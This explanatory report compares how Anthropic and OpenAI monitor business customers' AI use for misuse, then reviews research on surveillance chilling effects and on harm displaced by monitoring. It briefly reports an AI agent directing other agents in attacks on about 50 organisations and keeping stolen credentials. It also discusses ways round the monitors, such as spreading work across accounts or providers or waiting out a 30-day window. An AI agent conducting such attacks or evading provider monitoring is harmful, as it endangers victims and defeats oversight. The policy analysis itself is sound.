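Stolen logins are another problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that misuse by thieves with a business's credentials is hard to detect without a record of the business's normal activity. According to Pogorelec, the company also reported in September on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of attacks it caught only because it had stored the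 text, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rule improved detection. Its explanation of the rule also gives no reason for choosing 30 days, and a patient attacker could wait longer than that between steps.

By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it had flagged the content or the law required it to keep a copy. It also let eligible organisations add their own encryption keys and receive records of who had looked at their data.

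### Why businesses objected

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company called retention essential but admitted that it posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the policy had angered some customers, and cited a *Wall Street Journal* article on a backlash in Silicon Valley. Businesses that handled large amounts of confidential data worried about an AI company storing or inspecting it.

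Anthropic says most of the businesses it consulted understood why retention helped security but had trouble reconciling it with their other obligations. A company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, update contracts and arrange audits. Many also work under rules about who may see legally privileged documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. For example, a reviewer at Anthropic who opened a flagged conversation from a bank might find the terms of an unannounced merger.

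This makes the businesses different from the drivers who turned down a monitoring device. A driver who dislikes being watched can accept a discount as compensation, because the privacy at stake is mostly the driver's own, but a law firm cannot give up its clients' confidentiality in exchange for a better model.

On 19 August, ten weeks after the rule took effect, OpenAI previewed a competing system that would monitor business customers over time without letting OpenAI's staff read their content. Anthropic announced its own alternative 13 days later. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributes the change to customers' concerns about how Anthropic would store and review their information. OpenAI's offer may have sped up Anthropic's work but did not start it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude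 logs stay in your cloud* reported that eight members of a security group for large American banks had already spent months on the design.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Both companies' new systems use customer custody, in which monitoring records stay in storage, or under encryption keys, that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced its version, Private Safety Processing. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, adds details from OpenAI's guide for developers. For a customer that stores its own records, the process runs as follows:

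1. The customer gets OpenAI's approval for ZDR and sets up storage in its own cloud account.
2. When the customer sends a request, software screens it individually, as under an ordinary ZDR agreement.
3. If a classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or the system picks it as part of a sample, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry showing where the record is, but no copy.
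4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together and look for patterns.
5. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

The sampling in step 3 limits what the system can find. OpenAI's announcement gives no sampling rate, but if the system stored, for example, 5% of the exchanges that no classifier had referred, the chance that it would keep both of the innocent-looking questions in Houze's example would be 0.25%. If the attacker sent 40 such questions, the chance that it would keep at least two would be 60%. A classifier may also refer exchanges that are only slightly odd, which would raise these chances. At any sampling rate, long campaigns are easier to catch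 than short ones, and a higher rate puts more ordinary work in the records.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Customers can choose any of three options: storing the data in their own cloud account, encrypting it with their own keys, and having only software review it. With the first option, the service transfers prompts and outputs to the customer's storage, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy afterwards.

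Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen logins or agents exceeding their instructions. When they find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or feed into its existing alert software. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records and decide whether the alarm is real.

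One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." But for customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its systems.

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. As The Stack pointed out, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can check for misuse, so monitoring remains a condition of access.

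| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the content sit? | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | In the customer's cloud account, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys? | Anthropic or its partner, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it turns on its own keys | The customer, if it chooses this |
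| What does the automated system read? | Each request, and 30 days of stored traffic | Each request, and stored exchanges that it flagged or sampled | Each request, and a rolling window of traffic |
| Who receives alerts? | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who may look at the content? | A few approved reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer, if it chooses review by software only |
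| Who can enforce the rules? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The customer first; Anthropic's announcement gives no procedure of its own |

In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over who should investigate. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Eight days after the article appeared, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

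Anthropic's temporary exemption for some customers, meant to last until EFS was ready, is hard to reconcile with its earlier argument. Those customers could use Fable 5 and its successors in internal applications without the stored record that Anthropic had called essential in August. Perhaps the company thought that large, identifiable businesses posed little risk, but in that case it could have exempted them in June.

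### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Letting the customer hold the records works well when the customer is the victim. A company whose login has been stolen wants to know and to lock the thief out. It will usually want to stop a dishonest employee too, but it may not find out about one who works on the security team that receives the alerts.

A customer that is itself planning an attack is much harder to deal with. The alert would warn the customer that the software had noticed something, and the customer would control the storage holding the evidence. It could change its methods or try to delete the records. In OpenAI's design, OpenAI still receives the category and severity of the alert and can suspend the account, but it would have to decide without reading what the customer wrote.

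For this reason OpenAI has kept the right to withdraw ZDR. Its data terms for developers describe two replacements that it can impose on a specific customer for particular models. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on systems it manages, but no person reads it unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

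Safety Retention resembles Anthropic's June rule but applies to one suspected customer instead of all customers. That is fairer to the others and gives investigators the text they need. Its weakness is that OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand. The notice gives an innocent company time to protect confidential work, but it also lets a guilty one stop or move to another provider. Safety Retention would also do little to recover what the customer wrote earlier, because the customer stores those records.

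Anthropic has been less specific. It has said that customers on the temporary ZDR arrangement remain subject to its classifiers and enforcement systems, and that it may withdraw the arrangement if they misuse the models. EFS probably leaves the company with at least that much power. But its announcement describes alerts that go directly to customers, and does not say whether Anthropic receives a copy or what happens if a customer ignores one.

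Anthropic and OpenAI each decide which businesses are eligible, which should keep out many sham customers. A determined attacker could still open accounts through several businesses or steal logins from them. Both companies want to detect misuse spread across accounts, but neither said in its announcement how the software would compare records that belong to different customers and are held under different keys. Detection would be harder still if an attacker divided the work between Amazon Bedrock and Google, because each would have only part of the evidence. A developer could similarly stay below a computing threshold by renting from several providers.

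### What the provider still learns

OpenAI and Anthropic promise that their staff will not read customers' content under these systems, but the promise does not cover their software. The model needs readable text to produce an answer, and the safety systems need it to detect harmful requests.

OpenAI also learns how serious each alert is and what type of activity it concerns, and its index shows which exchanges the system stored. If a drug company suddenly produced a series of biology alerts, OpenAI might guess something about the company's research without reading any of the exchanges.

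OpenAI keeps some data even from customers with ZDR agreements. If software detects possible child sexual abuse in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for staff to review, because American law requires it to report such material. Some services are also ineligible for ZDR, including uploaded files, saved conversations and one of OpenAI's interfaces for running agents. These all keep data until the customer deletes it, so a business with a ZDR agreement can still leave documents with OpenAI by using them.

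The greatest loss of privacy may come after a false alarm. Anthropic accepts that human reviewers are useful for confirming real misuse and dismissing mistakes. Under OpenAI's design, nobody at the company can review the original text unless the customer hands it over. A law firm that OpenAI wrongly suspends may have to choose between losing access to the model and disclosing a client's documents. The firm's lawyers can read the flagged conversation and conclude that it was harmless, but OpenAI has no obvious way to confirm this without seeing the conversation.

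According to Gogia, ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer. A large bank already has people trained to investigate security alerts, but a company with 20 employees may have nobody who can tell whether a pattern across several hundred requests is an attack or a badly written program.

Customer custody may also make employees easier for their employer to monitor. It keeps their prompts away from staff at the AI company, but stores them where the employer controls access and sends alerts about employees' activity to the employer's security team. Employees who worry more about their manager than about Anthropic staff might have preferred the 30-day rule.

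### What outsiders can check

A customer that stores its own records can check some of the promises itself. It can see what the system writes to its storage, set who has access and log each access. If it also controls the encryption keys, the provider cannot decrypt the records alone. But the customer cannot check what happens to a prompt on the provider's computers while the model is answering it, so it still has to trust that the provider has not made another copy.

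OpenAI is testing a way to close that gap. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial of Private Inference with a small group of customers. Private Inference uses confidential computing, in which special hardware isolates data from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it. The hardware also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running. In principle, customers can check the attestation and refuse to send data if the software is not what they expect.

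OpenAI's Private Inference is at an early test stage and is separate from Private Safety Processing. EFS uses access controls to keep people from seeing the content, and Anthropic's announcement does not mention hardware that would prove the controls are working. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that both companies are replacing promises not to look with systems that make looking impossible.

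Attestation can show a customer that the provider is running a particular program, but somebody still has to inspect the program to find out whether it leaks data. That inspection is out of date whenever the provider updates the program. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds these systems, lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals, security incidents and the question of which parts of the system a customer has to trust.

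Checking whether the monitoring catches anyone is harder still. Neither announcement gives figures for how many attacks the systems detect or how often they raise false alarms, and Anthropic's omits the length of its rolling window. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its data terms now refer customers to an appendix of that paper, so it has appeared. But customers would need test results as well as a description of the design to judge whether they gain much safety for the loss of privacy.

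Letting customers hold the records could even make such evidence harder to collect. When Anthropic stored the conversations, its reviewers could read the flagged ones and work out how many were real attacks. With EFS, each customer learns only about its own alerts, and few businesses will want to publish how often someone misused their accounts. Anthropic also does not train its classifiers on this data, which protects customers but prevents Anthropic from using the classifiers' errors directly to improve them.

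### Who was offered the alternative

By late November neither system was open to every business. OpenAI had begun rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, and customers still needed its approval for ZDR. EFS entered public beta on 24 November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). Microsoft's cloud service did not yet support EFS. Customers had to be eligible, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that submitting the form does not guarantee access. The original 30-day rule remained the default for everyone else who used the covered models.

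The businesses that shaped EFS were mostly large. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest American companies by revenue) and all the American banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. They were still monitored, but less than three months after Anthropic had imposed a single rule on all of them, they persuaded it to change who kept the records and who investigated the alerts.

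Neither company offered consumers an equivalent. Anthropic continued to store their conversations, and OpenAI left the data settings for its free and paid personal plans unchanged. ZDR had never covered those plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted. A doctor who describes a patient's illness through a hospital's account may therefore have protection that the patient lacks when asking about the same illness at home.

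Bargaining power explains part of this difference, but it would also be hard to let individuals hold their own records. A business can investigate its employees, whereas an alert about a personal account would go to the person under suspicion. Most people have no cloud storage set up for such records and no security staff to read them.

An AI company could still give consumers some of the same protection, for instance by encrypting their conversations with a key on the user's phone and letting only software review them. Its staff would then lose the ability to read a flagged conversation and decide whether to call the police, as OpenAI's reviewers had to do with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. A company might reasonably refuse to give up that ability. It could instead make a narrower promise that staff will open a conversation only after a serious flag, and give consumers a record of each time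 someone does. Anthropic already offers eligible businesses such a record under the 30-day rule.

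## When users of monitored AI services lose trust or hold back

Large businesses that disliked Anthropic's storage rule negotiated a different one. Someone with a personal account can only complain, say less or leave, and people who do one often do not do the others. After the US government's internet surveillance became public in 2013, Facebook reported that people trusted it less but used it as often as before, according to *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*. In Germany, mistrust of how governments and companies handle data rose nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority of internet users said they had changed how they managed their data.

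Surveys can measure complaints, and a company can count the customers who leave. Users who stay but say less are harder to detect, because the questions they don't ask leave no record. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful activity because they believe someone is watching.

### Wikipedia traffic after the 2013 disclosures

The best-known studies of chilling effects treat June 2013 as a natural experiment. That month, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from large American internet companies. If people then suddenly read less about sensitive subjects, fear of surveillance is a plausible reason.

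Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted 81 million views of 48 English Wikipedia articles between January 2012 and August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "Taliban". Average monthly views fell by 19%, from about 2.78 million before the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance to 2.25 million after.

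A simple average would mislead if traffic was already falling. Penney therefore fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

views = a + b × month + c × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + d × (months since the disclosures)

Here a is the starting level, b is the monthly growth before June 2013, c is the sudden change that month, and d is the change in monthly growth afterwards. A chilling effect should make c negative, and one that deepens over time should make d negative too.

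The estimated sudden drop was 995,085 views, about a third of May's total. But two wars in Gaza had distorted the figures. The article on Hamas drew 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, the sudden drop was 24%, and monthly growth of about 41,000 views turned into a monthly decline of 26,000.

English Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers in June 2013, so Penney compared the terrorism articles with others that were less likely to worry anyone.

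| Articles | Sudden drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | 24% |
| The 30 terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy concerns | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security, mostly government agencies | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

The terrorism articles lost the most readers, but the size of the difference depends on the comparison. Traffic to the 30 most sensitive articles fell 24 points more than traffic to those on infrastructure, but only seven points more than traffic to those on domestic security. Penney calls the drop for the security articles statistically insignificant, although the study reports a p-value of 0.010 for it, which researchers would normally call significant. The case for a chilling effect also depends partly on the choice of statistical method. When Penney adjusted for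 the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last, the drop for the security articles shrank to 7%, while the drop for the terrorism articles was still 25%.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised the care of Penney's study but pointed out that its article counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for the whole of Wikipedia covered every platform, so the two are not directly comparable. The move to phones could explain some of the long decline, but probably not a sudden drop in one month. News events are another possible cause. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have sent extra readers to articles about bombs and terrorism, making the following months look worse by comparison.

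Penney acknowledges other limits. Surveillance potentially affected everyone, so the study had no unaffected group to serve as a control. The data do not show which country readers were in, or whether they read about the same subjects on another site.

Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so the typical person would not have avoided most of the subjects. "Car bomb" and "dirty bomb" scored about 3.4. A drop of around a quarter would fit these answers if a nervous minority stopped reading and everyone else continued.

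Penney later called the Wikipedia results "clear and compelling evidence" in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*. The results make some chilling effect likely, but its size and duration remain uncertain.

### Google searches and privacy tools

Marthews and Tucker studied Google searches in 41 countries before and after the same disclosures. They compared neutral search terms with terms that might embarrass people or get them into trouble with the US government. Searches for both kinds of sensitive term fell, by 5% according to Penney. The data came from Google Trends, which measures a term's popularity relative to other searches, so they don't show how many people held back. Some people may have searched elsewhere, since traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, rose at the same time.

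Tucker explained in a note published by Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that she had seen reasons to doubt there would be any effect. Marthews and Tucker give one reason in a later chapter, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*. A driver who sees a police car by the road may panic, but may hardly react to a programme that collects data on everybody, because the police car is a much stronger sign of interest in that driver. Marthews and Tucker nevertheless conclude that mass surveillance has a meaningful chilling effect.

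On this reasoning, an AI company's privacy policy, which applies to everyone, should worry users less than a message telling them that a monitor has flagged something they have just written.

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found little lasting change in how Americans protected their privacy between May 2013 and January 2014. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4% in the first week of news coverage about Snowden and then fell below their earlier level, even though the coverage continued. Use of Tor, a system that hides people's location and browsing, grew by at most 10%, or 15,000 users, and only for a few weeks.

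This suggests that few people were worried enough to make an effort. It does not contradict the Wikipedia study, because someone who decides not to read about car bombs doesn't need special software. Holding back is easier than installing a privacy tool, and people may barely notice they are doing it.

### A randomised test of surveillance reminders

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment, so news events cannot explain its results. Over six weeks in 2023, 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland received 19 prompts on their phones or computers, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, they had a 70% chance of getting versions that mentioned the collection of people's data. For example, one article described a new ban on abortion in some American states, and the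 version that mentioned data collection described women who were deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used against them under the ban.

Participants then said how comfortable they would be giving their opinion on the subject online. They could search for information about it and paste in a link. Some subjects also came with a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, which they could decline to answer.

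The reminders made people less willing to do each of the three. Comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that someone was comfortable searching fell by 13%, and the odds of answering the personal question fell by 23%. These changes are modest. If 80% of people would be comfortable searching without a reminder, about 78% would be with one. If 90% would answer the question without a reminder, about 87% would with one.

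Participants already felt watched without a reminder, rating their sense of surveillance at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.77 when they were given one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a small extra reminder and cannot show how much people were already holding back. Some of the articles also gave readers a specific reason to hide information, so a vaguer notice might have had less effect.

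There was little sign that the effect built up. People who happened to get more reminders were slightly less comfortable searching overall, but no less comfortable sharing opinions or answering personal questions. Over the six weeks, participants generally became more willing to share their opinions.

Monitoring could affect chatbot use more than it affects web searches or Wikipedia reading. A search for "chest pain" reveals less than a message giving the person's age, medication and drinking habits, and the chatbot needs such details to give a useful answer. A user who withholds them may keep using the service but get worse advice. But a chatbot also replies as if the exchange were private, which could make people forget that anyone else might read it. Data on Wikipedia views and web searches cannot settle which tendency is stronger.

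### Contractors and advertising trackers

In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* covered an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media and advised people who use ChatGPT as a therapist or private sounding board to think twice before sending a message. OpenAI's policy on reporting threats to the police had already angered users in 2025. People can accept trained staff reading a conversation about a planned shooting and still object to a contractor reading one about their marriage.

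Conversations can also reach companies that users have never heard of. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined the websites of nine well-known AI services, and the Android apps of the eight that had one, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a study led by the Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks. All nine services used at least one outside advertising or tracking service, and the researchers identified 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the websites and three of the apps disclosed material from conversations to outside services. The material included web addresses, titles, prompts and screenshots, often with an identifier that could link it to a particular user.

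A conversation's title alone may expose a secret, since the service usually writes it to summarise what the user asked. Some services also gave conversations a public web address with no access control, so a tracking company that received the address could read the whole exchange. Some trackers started only after the user accepted non-essential cookies. The study shows what the services sent, but not whether anyone at the receiving companies read it.

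Advertising gives AI companies a reason to allow more trackers. Oliveira and colleagues cite a Reuters report that OpenAI worked with the advertising company Criteo in early 2026 to test ads with American users of the free version of ChatGPT.

Commercial use of conversations could damage trust in safety monitoring even if separate systems handle the two. Users have to take the company's word for what happens to their text after safety software checks it. A user who learns that a conversation's title went to an advertising firm has good reason to doubt what the company says about safety monitoring too.

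Careful companies may also lose some trust because of careless ones, since most users do not know which of the nine services sent prompts to outside trackers. A careful company could protect itself by barring these trackers from pages that contain conversations and letting independent researchers confirm that it has done so.

### Whether visible monitoring can raise trust

Some users have reasons to welcome monitoring, such as protection from a faulty agent or a stolen login. The GAO found that monitoring makes some employees feel safer.

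Festic and colleagues summarise several studies that help test this idea. In one, Stoycheff showed 540 Americans a website notice about either the collection of their data or content moderation, the removal of posts that break a site's rules. Both notices caused negative feelings, but only the one about data collection had a chilling effect. Maaß and colleagues examined more than 7 million comments posted on German Facebook pages before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. The share of deleted comments rose slightly, but the researchers found no sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments.

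Enforcing known rules may therefore inhibit people less than collecting data about them for unstated reasons. That would favour a monitor that tells users what it looks for. But the moderation notice still made people feel worse, so these results support only the claim that visible enforcement may do little harm, not that it makes people trust the company more.

Telling people about data collection also seems fairly safe. Stubenvoll and Binder taught some of their 500 participants, mostly female Austrian students, about online data collection. The lessons had no significant effect on behaviour, and students who learned the facts about data collection reported less of a chilling effect over time. This fits the workplace finding that people have better attitudes to monitoring when their employer explains it. It also weakens companies' excuse that saying more about monitoring would frighten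 customers. However, people in distress talking to a chatbot may react differently from students in a study, and a general lesson about data is less alarming than a warning that the message on the screen is being monitored.

Strycharz and Segijn compared methods of collecting data for digital advertising in the United States and the Netherlands. Chilling effects varied by method and were more common among Americans. A company should therefore be wary of applying a result from one country, or one kind of notice, to all its users.

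An AI company could test the claim about trust by randomly assigning users to one of two review processes and telling them truthfully which one applies to them. In one process, only software would read flagged conversations, and in the other, staff could read them too. The company could also offer some users a way to appeal. It would then ask users how much they trusted the service, count how often they returned, and have software count conversations on subjects such as health without storing the text.

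The test would have to be large. Suppose 2% of conversations normally concern a sensitive subject and a notice reduces that share by a twentieth, to 1.9%, which matches the proportional drop in Google searches. Detecting the change reliably would take about 300,000 conversations in each group, even if every conversation came from a different person. A large AI company could easily collect that many, but a university would struggle to.

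### What growing use can hide

AI services kept gaining users while these reports appeared, so new users outnumbered any who left over privacy controversies. We can infer very little from this growth about whether users hold back.

A chilling effect can easily go unnoticed in total usage figures. In May 2013, the terrorism articles on English Wikipedia had about 3 million views, out of roughly 10 billion for the whole site. If fear had stopped a quarter of those 3 million views, total traffic would have fallen by less than 0.01%. Chatbot use could likewise keep rising while people stopped asking about abortion, debt or a crime they had witnessed.

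Some users have probably weighed the risk and decided that the service is worth it. Others do not know what happens to their conversations. The trackers that Oliveira and colleagues found work in the background, and people cannot object to a disclosure they never see. Their continued use of the service is not a sign of acceptance, just as continued driving was not for Smart Driver users.

Dependence can also keep people on a service they distrust. In a survey of Dutch and American media users by Strycharz and colleagues, younger people were unwilling to change their habits because they relied on their phones. A student whose classmates all use a chatbot, or an employee whose company has chosen one, may feel much the same. Latzer and colleagues surveyed 1,202 Swiss internet users, and between 20% and 45% said they held back in various ways because of data collection, though they all still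 used the internet.

### When trust is most likely to fall

People are most likely to hold back when the subject is sensitive and something reminds them of surveillance just before they write. The Swiss experiment is the best evidence for this, though the effects were small. The Wikipedia and Google studies also support it for subjects that might interest a government. Monitoring an AI service will therefore probably have less effect on requests for recipes or computer code than on questions about drugs, illegal immigration or mental illness.

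Users probably also hold back more when the possible consequences are worse. A police officer, employer or immigration official who reads a conversation can do the user more harm than an advertiser can. OpenAI's looser threshold for contacting the police would therefore deter users more than its automated checks, even though the checks affect far more conversations. The company could limit this effect by publishing how many conversations its staff read and how many they report. If the numbers are low, most users would learn that their own risk is tiny.

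People are most likely to lose trust in the company, as opposed to becoming less willing to write, when they learn from the news that it has used their conversations for something it never made clear. The evidence comes mainly from cases such as General Motors, where the discovery led to an outcry and the end of the product. An AI company that uses conversations for both safety and advertising risks the same reaction. It could reduce that risk by keeping safety records out of advertising and training.

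Monitoring can defeat part of its own purpose if it makes users hold back. Someone who fears that a stranger or the police will read their messages may not mention thoughts of self-harm, and nothing will prompt ChatGPT to suggest a helpline.

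## When risky activity moves to unmonitored channels

Monitoring could reduce misuse of an AI company's own service by driving misusers to another model, where they might do as much damage or more.

### A test for total harm

A simple calculation shows when monitoring reduces harm overall despite this displacement. The numbers are an illustration, because nobody has measured them for AI. Let

- e be the share of would-be misusers who leave because of the monitoring,
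- r be the harm each of them does elsewhere, relative to the harm they would have done on the service without monitoring, and
- q be the share of harm that monitoring prevents among those who stay.

Count the harm without monitoring as 1. With monitoring, the people who stay do (1 − e)(1 − q) and the people who leave do e × r. Total harm falls if these add up to less than 1, which is the same as

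q > e(r − 1) ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose 100 misusers would each do one unit of harm, and r is 1.5. If 20 of them leave, they do 30 units elsewhere, so the total falls only if the 80 who stay do less than 70, which means monitoring has to prevent more than 12.5% of their harm. If 50 leave, they do 75 units, and monitoring has to prevent more than half of the harm from the rest. If more than two-thirds leave, they do more than 100 units, so even perfect monitoring cannot reduce the total.

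| Share who leave (e) | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Harm falls anyway | 2.2% | 5.6% | 22% |
| 20% | Harm falls anyway | 5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 50% | Harm falls anyway | 20% | 50% | Impossible |

The table gives the share of harm that monitoring must prevent among those who stay. When r is below 1, total harm falls even if monitoring catches nobody, because leaving itself reduces harm.

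A provider can be badly misled because it sees only its own service. Suppose half the misusers leave, r is 1.5, and monitoring prevents 30% of the harm from the rest. Harm on the service falls from 100 units to 35, while those who left cause 75 units elsewhere. The provider could truthfully announce a 65% drop even though total harm had risen to 110 units.

The people who leave are also unlikely to be typical users. The most serious misusers have the most to gain from avoiding a monitor, just as safer drivers had more to gain from telematics. If the fifth of users who leave would have done 60% of the harm, then e is 0.6, and with r at 1.5, monitoring must prevent more than 75% of the remaining harm.

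The value of r rises if the other service has no safeguards, or if nobody there reports threats or keeps records for investigators. It also rises if the substitute is more dangerous, such as heroin in place of a prescribed pill. It falls if the substitute works less well, costs more or takes skill to set up. People who give up the activity altogether count as leavers who do no harm, so they lower the average.

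### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023 Louisiana became the first US state to make pornography sites verify that their visitors are adults, using identity documents or a commercial checking service. Another 24 states followed. Pornhub, the largest site, ran checks in Louisiana but blocked visitors from almost all of the other 24. XVideos, a rival based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws, so its visitors noticed no change.

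In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google data to measure how searches changed under state age-verification laws. They used states without these laws to estimate how searches would otherwise have developed. Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected, searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, were 23.6% higher. The researchers had registered their method in advance, and other reasonable methods gave results in the same direction.

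These percentages cannot be added together because each is measured from a different starting level. Google's data also do not show searchers' ages or whether those who searched for a VPN went on to use one. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), concludes that people probably watched less pornography overall, but searches alone cannot show how much less.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, had better data for that purpose. They used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users between 2022 and 2024. The records showed visits to a site even when the user had hidden their location from it. About half the time that people spent on the 25 largest adult sites before the restrictions went to sites that never obeyed the laws. The rest of the time was on sites that did restrict access, and it divided as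 follows:

| What happened to time on the restricted sites | Share |
|---|---|
| Continued on the same sites | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 21% |
| Stopped | 21% |

Overall, time on the 25 sites fell by about 10%. Brown and colleagues did not observe VPN use directly, but they think it explains most of the time people still spent there.

If hours are a fair measure of harm, the laws did some good, because about as much time stopped as moved to sites that ignored the law. The gain would disappear only if an hour on those sites did twice as much harm as an hour on sites that obeyed it. The study did not measure harm, though, and its panel included only adults, while the laws aim to protect children. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, which might suggest that teenagers are hard to deter. But on desktop computers, use fell more in households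 with children than in those without.

These studies also measure the effect of something harsher than monitored access, because in most of the states even adults willing to show identification could not use Pornhub. An AI company that requires monitoring should lose a smaller share of its users, since those who accept it can stay.

### Prescription databases and heroin

Displacement can do far more damage when the substitute is deadlier. Nearly every US state has a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs, which helps doctors spot patients who get opioid painkillers from several doctors at once. Many states require doctors to check it before prescribing. A patient whose prescription is cut off as a result may stop taking opioids, get treatment or buy heroin.

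*Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic* (KC, Kim and Liu, 2022) compared changes in states that introduced such mandates with changes in states that did not. Opioid prescriptions fell by 6.1%. Heroin deaths rose by 6.37 per million people a year, an increase of 50.1%, and the rise was larger where the mandate was stronger. In an interview for Emory Business' *Mandated restrictions on opioid prescriptions have unintended and deadly consequences* (2024), KC pointed out that nobody controls the quality of street drugs or how often people take them. This lack of control makes r much greater than 1.

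NBER's *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022) summarises a study by Balestra and colleagues, which drew on differences in when states introduced the databases. They estimated that one in six people who lost access to prescription opioids started using heroin. Deaths from common prescription opioids fell by 7%, but a rise in deaths from heroin and fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, offset that fall.

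Under the test, a minority of leavers can offset the deaths prevented among everyone else. Suppose the group consists of everyone who lost a prescription, one in six of them moves to heroin, and the group's total deaths do not change. Setting the two sides of the test equal then gives r = 1 + 5q. If the policy prevented half the deaths among the other five-sixths, heroin would only have to make the leavers 3.5 times as likely to die as before. This is a simplification, since some people found pills elsewhere and many who lost prescriptions were ordinary pain patients.

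Other studies disagree about how often people switched. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) linked mandates to fewer deaths from natural opioids and methadone. It reported more heroin deaths after states passed laws on pain clinics and on access to an overdose antidote, but not after mandates. AJMC's *Study finds prescription drug monitoring programs ineffective* (2018) describes an earlier review in which only three of 17 studies found that heroin deaths rose after the databases began.

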